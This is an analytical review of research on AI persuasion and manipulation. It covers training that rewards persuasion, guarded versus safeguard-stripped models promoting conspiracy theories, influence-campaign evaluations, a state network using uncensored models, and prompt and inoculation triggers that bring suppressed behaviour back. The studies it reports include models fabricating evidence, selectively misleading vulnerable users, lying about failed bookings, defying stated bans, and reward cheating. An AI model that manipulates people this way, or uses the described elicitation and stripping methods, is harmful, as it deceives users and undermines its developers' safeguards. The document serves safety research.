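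A model can lose the habit of declining requests without gaining a tendency to manipulate. If someone asks for advice about a loan, a model that rarely declines may still answer honestly, because there is nothing in the question to decline, while a model that tends to manipulate would add a false deadline without being asked. In the negotiation games, the fine-tuned model lost by giving in to pressure, so its losses show only that it declined less.

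The two problems also need different tests. Sadab and colleagues point out that nobody in their game asks for anything prohibited, so a standard test of harmful requests would miss the change. A test of whether a model gives away money would miss the unprompted persuasion that Chang and colleagues found.

### Rewarding sales, votes and approval

A developer can also let a model try different messages and reinforce the ones that work. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote product pitches, campaign statements and social media posts for a simulated audience. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred, while instructing it to stay truthful.

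The models became more successful and, in most of the tests, less honest or more inflammatory. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, though silicone wasn't in the product description. A campaign statement that had praised a candidate as a defender of the Constitution attacked the "radical progressive left" after training.

The percentages that El and Zou report make some of these changes sound larger than they were. Llama's misrepresentation rose by 14%, from 2.3% of pitches to 2.6%, or about three more pitches out of 1,024. The biggest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.7% to 4.8%. On the same task, Llama's disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

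The results also depended on the audience. With a second set of simulated people, misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric in elections still rose, but disinformation in elections did not change on average. The gain in skill carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger effect. The researchers used records of historical trials at London's Old Bailey to build a game in which one model plays the prosecutor and another plays a juror. The prosecutor has a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify facts it made up. They trained two small Qwen models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them mainly for how much they raised the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt.

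After training, the smaller model raised a hard-to-convince juror's belief by an average of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.49. Invented facts rose from about one per game to more than six. The models also pressured the juror more, for instance by urging it to update its belief. They invented more facts when playing a house seller or a nutritionist too, although their training had included neither task.

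The models may have made up some of these facts by mistake. Wei and colleagues showed the models facts that they or their earlier versions had invented and asked whether each was true. The more persuasion training a model had received, the more often it accepted an invented fact as real evidence. The training apparently made the models worse at recognizing falsehoods, as well as more likely to produce them.

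Fabrication seems to have worked better on the simulated juror than on people in the UK experiments. In the trial game, false information was among the strategies most closely associated with a larger change in the juror's belief, along with honest ones such as logical argument. The same model played the juror and identified the fabrications, so its weaknesses could have affected both the changes in belief and the labeling. Training against simulated listeners may therefore teach a model to lie, even if its lies would work less well on people.

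Training can teach a model to mislead only certain people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to win approval from simulated users. In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in users who would reward it for doing so. It did this even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, and it still gave the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language detected little or no change.

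*Selling in the Wild* (2026), by contrast, reports a field trial of Javo, a shopping assistant trained on commercial conversations. Javo made unsupported claims in 0.15% of audited turns and used prohibited pressure tactics in 0.01%, compared with 0.56% and 0.05% for an agent built on a leading general model. Javo was also more likely to ask what customers needed before recommending something, and shoppers who used it returned their orders about as often as those who had no assistant. The trial shows that a model trained to sell can stay within strict limits on honesty and pressure, but it can't show how training changed Javo because it compares two different agents.

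### Why restraint weakens

Training for persuasion could weaken restraint in at least three ways. It may overwrite the restraint by rewarding behavior that earlier training had discouraged. It may teach the model a persuader's role, which the model then carries into conversations that don't call for it. Or the training data may contain no refusals, so the habit of declining fades.

The lack of refusals in the training data best fits the results of the negotiation games, where the fine-tuned model became more compliant. Sadab and colleagues also trained a different small model on 842 replies from agents that had kept all their money. The share it gave away fell from 94.8% to 1.0%, so examples of refusal can teach a model to refuse. But they didn't repeat the persuasion training with refusals added, which would show whether their absence caused the problem. They also ran the original model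 through an online service and the fine-tuned one as a compressed local copy, which could account for some of the difference.

Qwen2.5 more likely began arguing for conspiracy theories because it had learned a persuader's role than because it had stopped refusing requests. Nobody had asked it to do anything it might decline, and it was contradicting its users, not giving in to them. Every reply in its training examples argued for one side, and the model went on to do this on topics that the examples never covered. Fine-tuning may instead have damaged the model more generally. Chang and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they had no comparison model trained on an equal amount of harmless text that didn't argue for anything.

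The model trained as a courtroom prosecutor also made things up when selling houses, but this is weaker evidence that it had taken on a persuader's role, because it was still instructed to persuade someone. A better test would be to ask it for ordinary advice.

Overwriting best explains what happens when developers reward results. If missing refusals were the main problem, good examples should have prevented the harmful behavior. But when Williams and colleagues mixed in safety data, up to three-quarters of the total, the behavior hardly decreased. Those may have been the wrong examples, since they covered different situations from the ones in which the model was learning to mislead people. Wei and colleagues, however, used examples from the trial game itself, training the models on arguments free of manipulation before reinforcement learning. This reduced the number of manipulative strategies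 per game by between 16% and 45%, but most of the improvement disappeared once the models were rewarded for changing the juror's mind.

Teaching the models to recognize invented facts didn't help either. They learned to do this almost perfectly but used about as many manipulative strategies as before. When their instructions listed the forbidden strategies, they sometimes noted the ban in their written reasoning and then used the strategies anyway. The models had the information they needed to avoid manipulation, but their training didn't reward them for using it.

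Changing the reward worked better. When Wei and colleagues subtracted points for manipulation, the number of manipulative strategies fell by more than half, although misleading the juror was harder to train away than coercion. Filtering the training data can have side effects. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations, their booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking.

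Training can overwrite a model's restraint in some cases and leave it intact in others. The model that learned to mislead 2% of its users still behaved properly with the rest. A developer who checked a random sample of its conversations could easily miss the change.

The penalties also made the gains in persuasiveness smaller. The two Qwen models became about 27% and 26% more persuasive with penalties, compared with roughly 76% and 132% without them. Starting from good examples written by a stronger model raised the gains with penalties to 31% and 49% and reduced manipulation further. At least in this game, a model could become both more persuasive and less manipulative, but a developer who wanted the largest effect on the juror would have had to accept more manipulation.

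## Persuasion by models with and without safeguards

Training a model to sell or argue can change both its skill and its restraint, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of losing restraint. A cleaner test is to compare two versions of the same model, one with its safeguards removed, after giving both the same instruction to persuade. Researchers have done this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They first counted how often each version tried to persuade simulated users, then measured how much each changed real people's beliefs.

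### Attempts on harmful topics

Kowal and colleagues counted persuasion attempts with the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which Chang and colleagues later adapted. The test has six categories of 100 claims each, ranging from harmless facts to plainly harmful proposals. The model being tested receives instructions to persuade a simulated user who starts with little or no belief in the claim. After each of three rounds, one model judges whether the persuader's latest message attempted to persuade, and another identifies refusals.

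Every model in the comparison argued for the harmless claims. The models differed most on the harmful proposals, which covered physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, sexual assault of minors and torture. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused nearly all of these. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for about 30% of them, and GPT-4o argued for most.

The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o to remove its safeguards and repeated the test. The attempt rates were:

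| Type of proposal | Standard GPT-4o | Unguarded GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Physical violence | 83% | 100% |
| Human trafficking | 67% | 100% |
| Mass murder | 48% | 93% |
| Sexual assault of minors | 54% | 99% |
| Torture | 91% | 100% |

Across the five categories, the average rose from about 69% to 98%. Fine-tuning removed nearly all of GPT-4o's restraint on these topics, but the model had less restraint to begin with than its reputation for refusing harmful requests would suggest.

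To compare persuasion with direct help, the researchers rewrote the harmful proposals as user requests for help. GPT-4o refused all 100. When its instructions told it to talk someone else into the same acts, it tried in 59 cases. It seems to have learned to refuse requests for help with terrible acts without learning to avoid promoting them. One possible reason is that safety training mostly shows models users with bad intentions, whereas in the persuasion test the user objects to the harm and the bad intentions are in the operator's instructions.

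These figures depend on a model's judgment of what counts as an attempt, so three researchers also labeled a sample of messages. The judge agreed with their majority view 84% of the time overall and 77% of the time on the harmful proposals. The researchers had left out refusals, which are easy to label, and deliberately included unusual cases, so agreement on ordinary messages may be higher. When five models judged the same GPT-4o conversations about harmful proposals, the measured attempt rate ranged from 56% to 65%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the user, the range was 57% to 74%. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but a rise from 48% to 93% is too large to come from the choice of judge.

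The judge was much worse at recognizing how intensely a model was trying to persuade. When the researchers told models to persuade at one of 100 levels of intensity, the judge identified the right level about 2% of the time. The attempt rates therefore don't show whether the unguarded GPT-4o argued well, and researchers needed experiments on people to find out.

### Changing people's beliefs

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 3,996 adults in the United States. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who gave ratings between 25 and 75. A model then argued for or against the theory in a text conversation, and the participant rated their confidence again. Most people sent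 four or five messages. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

The first experiment used an unguarded version of GPT-4o. FAR.AI, the research organization behind the Attempt to Persuade Eval, had fine-tuned it to refuse as little as possible while keeping its abilities. The second experiment used the standard version. Both versions were told to make the most compelling case they could and were allowed to invent evidence.

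| | Unguarded GPT-4o | Standard GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 |
| Attempt rate when promoting the theory | 97% | 97% |
| Rise in belief after promotion | 13.6 points | 11.9 points |
| Fall in belief after debunking | 12.1 points | 12.9 points |
| False claims when promoting | 26.5% | 22.8% |
| False claims when debunking | 11.8% | 4.5% |

The standard model promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the version without safeguards. The safeguards barely restrained it on this task, so removing them changed little. The version without safeguards raised belief by 1.7 points more, but the margin of error runs from 0.4 points less to 3.9 points more, so the difference could easily be chance.

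The comparison is more informative about persuasive skill, and debunking is the fairer test of it because the standard model had no reason to hold back there. The unguarded version did about 0.7 points worse on that task. The margin of error allows for a loss of up to 3.7 points, more than a quarter of the standard model's effect, or for a small gain. The unguarded version also wrote less, about 820 words per conversation compared with 1,250. So the retraining left most of GPT-4o's persuasive skill in place, and perhaps all of it. The main weakness of this comparison is that the researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of randomly assigning people to a version.

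Fine-tuning changed the model's honesty more than its skill at persuasion. When debunking, the unguarded model made false claims more than twice as often as the standard one, even though the facts already supported its case. The standard model was also allowed to invent evidence but mostly didn't when debunking. Fine-tuning may have removed the model's reluctance to lie or made it worse at judging what was true.

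Some people's beliefs shifted sharply. One participant's confidence that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior rose from 49% to 99% after standard GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence. But debunking produced large shifts more often than promotion did. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while promotion moved 7% that far.

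Participants didn't seem to notice when the model was misleading them. They rated the promoting model higher than the debunking one for the strength of its arguments, for telling them something new and for being collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. This may be partly because they had picked theories they half believed, so the promoting model was agreeing with them. Across all four experiments combined, people who already trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction, while people who used it often were harder to persuade.

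Everyone who had talked with a promoting model then had a second conversation, in which another copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. The participant whose belief in the aircraft theory had reached 99% dropped to 10%. In the first experiment, belief fell by an average of 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points less convinced than they were before the first conversation. These false beliefs were easy to correct, at least when the correction came immediately from a model that could read the whole earlier conversation. Someone misled by a chatbot at home is unlikely to get a similar correction.

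The experiments had no control group without persuasion. Costello and colleagues instead relied on earlier studies with the same design, in which people who chatted with a model about something unrelated barely changed their minds. A general drift in the ratings also couldn't explain why belief rose in one group and fell in the other.

### An instruction to be truthful

In the third experiment, 818 people talked with standard GPT-4o, which was no longer allowed to invent evidence and was told to use only accurate arguments. Promotion now raised belief by just 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11.0. The share of false claims in the promoting conversations fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

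The effect shrank for two reasons. First, the attempt rate dropped to 85.2%, and in many of the remaining conversations the model argued against the theory as it laid out the facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. Second, the model was less persuasive when it did promote the theory. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the conversations without an attempt, but judging by their figures, the two causes seem to have mattered about equally. The overall average was 4.6 points, so the conversations with an attempt must have raised belief by about 7.8 points. Weaker arguments account for the drop from 11.9 to 7.8, and the conversations without an attempt account for the rest.

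A rise of 7.8 points from mostly accurate claims is still considerable. The researchers call this technique paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. A model promoting the idea that NASA faked the moon landings might mention that the agency erased some of its original tapes but not that other recordings survive. Breakey's account of rational manipulation covers this kind of omission. Lying wasn't essential in the earlier experiments either. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points with the unguarded model and 11.5 with the standard one, close to the averages for all conversations.

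This makes manipulation hard to detect by fact-checking, because each statement may be accurate. It also means a model can lose its restraint from manipulation while each sentence it writes remains accurate.

The truthfulness instruction is a line of text that the operator writes, not trained restraint, and an operator who wants to spread a conspiracy theory will leave it out. Costello and colleagues present the instruction as a proof of concept, and they label the whole experiment exploratory because they didn't register it separately in advance. The experiment does show that GPT-4o could tell true claims from false ones well enough to follow the instruction, but by default it didn't use that ability to keep its arguments honest.

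### Four later models

The fourth experiment brought in models from four companies, with their default safeguards and the original permission to invent evidence. The 1,272 participants were each assigned one model at random. When the instructions were to promote the conspiracy theory, the results were:

| Model | Attempt rate | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
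| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 points | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | −14.0 points | 3.6% |

Claude, Grok and Gemini all raised belief more than GPT-4o had. They may be more skilled at persuasion, but they also wrote about twice as much per conversation, and the participants were on average about a decade younger than those in the first two experiments. Claude had the largest effect while making false claims less than half as often as Gemini, which is further evidence that these models don't rely on invented facts to persuade.

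GPT-5.2 was instructed to make participants believe the conspiracy theory more, but it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in 15.6%. It lowered belief in this group by 14 points, so it clearly had persuasive skill.

A company can therefore train a highly capable model to withhold a skill that its rivals' models use freely. The restraint seems to come from the model itself, because a separate filter could have produced the refusals but couldn't have written arguments against the theory. However, the model still promoted the theory in about one conversation in five.

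Costello and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 only as OpenAI supplies it, so their results don't show whether its restraint would survive fine-tuning. The obvious next step is to repeat their first experiment on GPT-5.2 with its safeguards removed. GPT-5.2 would start with much more restraint than GPT-4o did, but a low attempt rate before fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a low rate afterward. GPT-4.1 initially refused every harmful request in one test, and harmless fine-tuning still removed some of that restraint.

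GPT-5.2 might behave differently from the models in studies of refusal. Those models relied heavily on stock opening phrases, while GPT-5.2 usually engaged with the subject and argued the opposite case, which takes a whole reply. If that behavior comes from something broader than a habit of refusing, such as a general preference for accurate claims, deleting a refusal direction or training away the refusal phrases might leave much of it in place. It could equally be another learned response that a few hundred examples would replace.

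In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the share of people who would publicly post in favor of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion by Claude or Grok increased it by less than 9 points, which could be chance, and promotion by Gemini made no clear difference. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. Nobody actually posted anything, so this is weaker evidence than the belief ratings, but it suggests that a 20-point shift in belief may lead to a much smaller change in behavior.

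### Restraint that depends on the topic

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, FAR.AI, February 2026) reports new Attempt to Persuade Eval results for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1 and Claude almost never argued for the plainly harmful proposals. Gemini 3 Pro argued for almost all of them without any jailbreak, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had argued for about 35%.

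The low rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude didn't extend to milder topics. Both models refused to promote conspiracy theories or the weakening of human control over AI only 15% to 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, promoted conspiracy theories in 97% of its conversations with Costello's participants. Evidently, a developer can train a model to refuse almost every request to promote violence without making it reluctant to promote conspiracy theories such as chemtrails.

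The difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is harder to interpret. A change in OpenAI's training between the two could explain why GPT-5.2 resisted so much more often, but the two tests also used different instructions. Costello and colleagues explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence, which may have made GPT-5.2 more likely to resist than if it had simply been asked to persuade. The same permission didn't have that effect on the other three models.

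Gemini 3 Pro's restraint depended heavily on how much it was set to reason before replying. It argued for about 90% of the harmful proposals with little reasoning and about 25% with more. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at either setting. A plainer version of the instructions lowered Gemini's rate only to 75%. The weights were the same throughout, so whatever restraint Gemini showed after longer reasoning was present all along, but an operator who chose the faster setting would rarely see it.

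Successive versions of Gemini Pro also varied widely, with no overall trend toward refusing. Gemini 2.0 Flash had argued for nearly all the harmful proposals, but Gemini 3 Flash did so much less often than Gemini 3 Pro. In the retest, Kowal and colleagues conclude that keeping these rates low takes deliberate training and testing. Google's most capable model was the least restrained, which is evidence against the view that restraint improves by itself as models become more capable.

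Google's own safety report on Gemini 3 Pro also found that the model was more inclined to manipulate than earlier ones, but it reported no evidence that the model manipulated people more effectively. Kowal and colleagues disagree with how Google presented the result on effectiveness. The average odds that a participant changed their mind had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but there were too few participants for a reliable estimate. Kowal and colleagues think Gemini 3 Pro is most likely more effective. The average supports their view, but the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no improvement.

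### Skill in versions without full safety training

Outside researchers have to strip a model's safeguards to see what it can do without them. The company that made the model can more easily keep a version that never received all of its safety training. Anthropic calls this a "helpful-only" version and uses it to test how well its models could run an online influence campaign.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests from July, describes a test in which the model has to run a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media platforms. It can create accounts, write posts and track how they perform. In one scenario, the aim is to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it is to inflame divisions between groups of citizens. The platforms ban accounts and limit how often they can post, so the model has to adapt. Anthropic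 runs each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reports the median score, out of 32, at the hardest level.

The helpful-only version of Opus 5 scored 23.5 on the voting scenario and 26.0 on the divisions scenario. Anthropic judged that it would still need a lot of human direction in a real campaign. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, reported that the helpful-only version scored 29.5 on the voting scenario and 28.5 on the divisions scenario. The fully trained versions of all these models refused both tasks.

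This result comes close to showing directly that skill and restraint are separate. Safety training determined whether the model took part, and a version with less of that training performed near the top of the scale. The result isn't evidence of how easily anyone could remove the restraint, because Anthropic never put the full restraint into the helpful-only version. Because the version with full safety training refused, its scores can't show whether that training weakened the underlying skill.

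The scores also measure how well the model carried out a campaign, not how many people it would have persuaded. Anthropic's most serious category of manipulation risk requires a model to run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and to be able to win people's trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing. Mythos 5.1 scored in the range for this category, but Anthropic called the result "inconclusive". The model scored near the maximum, where the test could no longer separate capable models from very capable ones. Its targets were also copies of Claude playing social media users. Both problems are reasons for caution about the result, and they leave Anthropic without a working measure of the risk until it finishes building a new test.

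The trained model's restraint was less complete in ordinary conversation. Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67% of single requests that broke Anthropic's rules on elections. In longer conversations, where a simulated user gradually pushed for more, it responded appropriately 90% of the time. In one of these, the user kept rewording a request for a list of invented supporters. The model declined each time, which would count as a success if only refusals were measured, but its replies also described how someone could put such a list together.

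Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models. It more often followed an operator's instructions to say something it knew was false when it judged the harm to be low. A business that wants a sales assistant to exaggerate would be giving roughly this kind of instruction, and the model's refusal to help with election campaigns would not protect the business's customers.

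### Stripped models in use

Models without safeguards are useful for influence operations, and at least one operation seems to have adopted them. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, describes a covert Russian network that set up more than 300 websites between January and September 2025. Most posed as local news outlets in countries such as the United States, France and Germany. Recorded Future judges that John Mark Dougan, a US citizen living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from Russian military intelligence.

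Recorded Future has several pieces of evidence that the network uses uncensored models on its own servers. Some of the fake news articles contain text a model wrote to its operator, including one from February 2025 that gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were biased and mentioned an uncensored version of Meta's Llama. Dougan also described asking TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to fine-tune models on. A later French television interview showed code on Dougan's screen that calls a program for running models locally, and Recorded Future found a login page for a similar program on a website linked to Dougan. *The Washington Post* had already reported that Russian military intelligence helped pay for the servers.

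Recorded Future considers it "very likely" that the network uses self-hosted, uncensored models, and the evidence supports this well. The evidence for which models it uses is much weaker. The report's key findings name two uncensored variants of Llama 3 as "likely" in use, but the detailed discussion says only that one of them is "potentially" in use, because both are popular and have knowledge cutoffs at about the right time. The report acknowledges that models often misstate their own cutoffs.

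The case shows that a state-backed operation was willing to use models stripped of their safeguards, but not that those models persuaded anyone. The network uses them mainly to rewrite real news stories, which makes its sites look established. The stories that spread widely tend to be separate fabrications, such as fake interviews with whistleblowers, which supportive influencers help circulate. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried such stories or attracted any mention on social media.

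Removing the safeguards may also have made Llama 3 8B worse at following instructions, which Recorded Future points out can happen when a model is uncensored. Careless editors published several articles with the model's confused requests for clarification still in them. But Llama 3 8B is small and might have made the same mistakes with its safeguards intact. The unguarded GPT-4o, a far more capable model, showed no comparable loss in conversation with Costello's participants.

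A test for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Latvia, compared a stripped model with ordinary ones. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026), in *Beyond Spam Bots*, gave eight models prompts designed to get past their safeguards and counted how often the replies broke the rules. One was an open model whose developers had removed its safety training. Five of the results were:

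| Model | Misinformation | Other harmful content | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped open model | 80% | 74.5% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.3% | 30.5% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 3.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 0.3% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.8% | 0% | 0.9% |

The stripped model was only slightly more willing than DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce misinformation, but far more willing to produce other harmful content, such as help with weapons or crime. GPT-4o's safeguards likewise mattered much more for violent proposals than for conspiracy theories.

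Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia don't name the model that the stripped version came from, so this can't be a before-and-after comparison. The original model may have been just as willing to write misinformation with its safeguards in place. The stripped version also produced less toxic language than Gemini or GPT-5, so losing its safeguards didn't make it worse in every way.

The test is worth repeating independently. The report credits Enkrypt AI as a contributor but doesn't describe what it did. The company sells AI security products, so it benefits when models look unsafe. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia also argue that Western governments should build models stripped of safeguards for their own influence operations, which is easier to justify if those models look powerful.

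Their scores count replies that broke the rules, whether or not anyone would have believed them. The report's only figures on persuasion come from a seven-day health campaign that reportedly reached more than 85,000 users and led 347 of them to repeat its claims. The report doesn't explain how these figures were measured or make clear whether the users were real or simulated.

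## How prompts and context bring back withheld behavior

Most people who use a language model can't change its weights, but they can change the text it responds to. Users can send messages and attach documents, and a business can also write standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation with a customer. If training has made a behavior rare without eliminating it, some of this text may bring it back.

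### A theorem about prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that if a model has any probability of showing a behavior, some prompt can draw it out. They describe the model as a mixture of two parts, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊.

P is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text. P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that the model's badly behaved and well-behaved parts assign to the same text. α is the weight of the badly behaved part before any prompt, which safety training makes small.

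A prompt changes these weights. If the badly behaved part is 100 times as likely as the other part to produce a given text, including that text in the prompt multiplies the odds in favor of the badly behaved part by 100.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. The badly behaved part must behave badly after every possible prompt, so that its average score, on a scale from −1 to +1, never rises above some negative number γ. It must also stay distinguishable from the other part, which means that each further sentence of its text adds more than β, on average, to the logarithm of those odds. Some prompt with

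(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences will then bring the whole model's average score below γ + ε, where ε is a small margin.

Suppose α is one in a million, β is 5 and ε is 0.1. The formula gives (13.8 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5 = 3.5, so a prompt of four sentences is enough. If further training made α a thousand times smaller, the prompt would need only about 1.4 more sentences. In this theory, making a behavior rarer gives little protection unless training removes it completely.

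Standing instructions to behave well also give limited protection, because a long enough prompt can outweigh them. In a conversation, the model's own good replies make the well-behaved part more likely, much as an opening refusal phrase makes the rest of a refusal more likely. The user therefore needs more text in total, but the theorem still applies.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat, using traits such as agreeableness. The model began to show the unwanted side of the trait after about three sentences, and its default safety instructions delayed this by about one sentence. Nobody can extract a badly behaved part from a real model, so the researchers used a separately fine-tuned model as a stand-in.

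The theorem assumes that a model has a distinct part that behaves badly after every prompt, but it doesn't show that real models meet its assumptions. Language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so no behavior is strictly impossible, but a tiny chance of one bad sentence is a much weaker condition than the one the theorem requires.

The second assumption may also fit manipulation poorly. If manipulative loan advice differs from honest advice only by leaving out a fee, most of its sentences give little evidence of which part of the model produced them. With β at 0.1 instead of 5, the formula gives a prompt length of 175 sentences. Shorter prompts might still work, since the formula gives only an upper limit on the length needed, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee that they do.

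The guarantee also covers only the model's next sentence and doesn't account for separate software that screens messages. Even where it holds, it shows only that a behavior can return, and the model may not be good at it.

### Training a behavior to depend on an instruction

Developers can deliberately make a behavior depend on the prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) introduced a method for training on data that contains both a wanted and an unwanted trait. In their simplest example, every answer to a set of math questions was in Spanish and in capital letters, and they wanted GPT-4.1 to learn only the capitals.

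Researchers fine-tuned a model on answers written in Spanish and in capitals, with an instruction in every training example that the model always speaks Spanish. When they removed the instruction and asked unrelated questions, the model almost always answered in English, often in capitals. A model trained on the same answers without the instruction learned to use both Spanish and capitals.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising. A model told to speak Spanish already gives Spanish words a high probability, so training on them changes it little, as with the predictable later words of a refusal. The instruction doesn't make capital letters more likely, so the model learns to use them in all situations.

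Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers taught a smaller model that Bob speaks Spanish. Telling the model that it was Bob then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar association between Alice and capital letters worked less well, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

The method can also limit emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. When the training instruction described the assistant as malicious, the model still learned to write insecure code but rarely misbehaved elsewhere.

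The result resembles what developers want for persuasion, because the behavior mostly stays absent until an instruction calls for it.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, came closest to a test involving persuasion, though the behavior they suppressed was toxicity. They trained a small Qwen model on replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, keeping only replies that were both persuasive and toxic. Four of the five training instructions that asked for hostile replies made the model less toxic when it later received no such instruction. Its persuasiveness rose slightly, but another model rated this, and its ratings may have favored politer writing.

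In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation increased compliance with instructions asking for the unwanted behavior. Small changes in wording also mattered when they tried to reduce a model's tendency to agree with wrong answers. Telling the model to "behave" as if an answer was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way.

### Triggers that nobody planned

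Researchers later looked for prompts that would bring the suppressed behavior back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) added an inoculating instruction to data that normally leads a model to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler, then trained copies of GPT-4.1 on it. When asked their name without any instruction, the copies never claimed to be Hitler, but they did so 90% of the time when the original instruction was restored.

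The researchers also asked general questions and counted misaligned answers, such as harmful advice or support for extreme views. The rate was 2% with no instruction but rose to 13% with some instructions, slightly above the 11% for models trained without inoculation. Some of these instructions raised the rate without bringing back the persona, so testing only for the persona would have missed the increase.

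In that experiment, the persona returned only under the original instruction or close paraphrases. A different inoculating instruction worked less predictably. Many copies again claimed to be Hitler under some harmless instructions that shared only a few words with it, and even under some with the opposite meaning. Under one of these, copies that differed only in random details of their training claimed to be Hitler anywhere from zero to 90% of the time. A developer therefore can't assume that a result from one training run will hold for the next.

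The subject of a conversation can be enough to bring back withheld behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. One in five was dangerous, and all the dangerous ones were for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Nobody had tried to get past a safeguard, and a tester who didn't know about the recipes would have had no reason to ask about fishing.

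Training that is closer to what companies do reduces the problem. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers instead of another model's, the rate of misaligned answers under the original instruction fell from 21.6% to 11.6%, and similar or opposite instructions no longer triggered any. For another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, training on written reasoning as well as answers lowered the rate to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude and found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. But they didn't test reinforcement learning themselves. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes later work in which inoculation only partly prevented models from cheating to earn rewards during reinforcement learning.

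Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) improved the method in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They set aside a small group of training examples free of the unwanted trait, repeated these under varied instructions that didn't ask for the trait, and inoculated the rest. Across six combinations of models and traits, the trait appeared less often under unrelated instructions than it did after ordinary inoculation, though the models still showed it on request.

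To limit that, they trained a version that showed the trait strongly only when the instruction included a password. With a wrong password, the model showed much less of it. A company could remove the password from messages sent by unauthorized users. This would come closer than anything so far to reserving a skill for approved customers, but it would protect only models the company runs itself.

How closely a prompt's wording matches the training instruction only roughly predicts whether it will bring a behavior back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time by default and 48.1% under its original training instruction.

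The researchers tried many other instructions and recorded the models' activations just before each reply. They ranked the instructions by how closely these activations resembled those from inoculated training, then compared this ranking with how misaligned the resulting answers were. The rank correlation (where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 when instructions were ranked by similarity in the meaning of the text. For a model trained to suppress capital letters, similarity of activations predicted the capitals very well, while similarity of meaning did not predict them at all.

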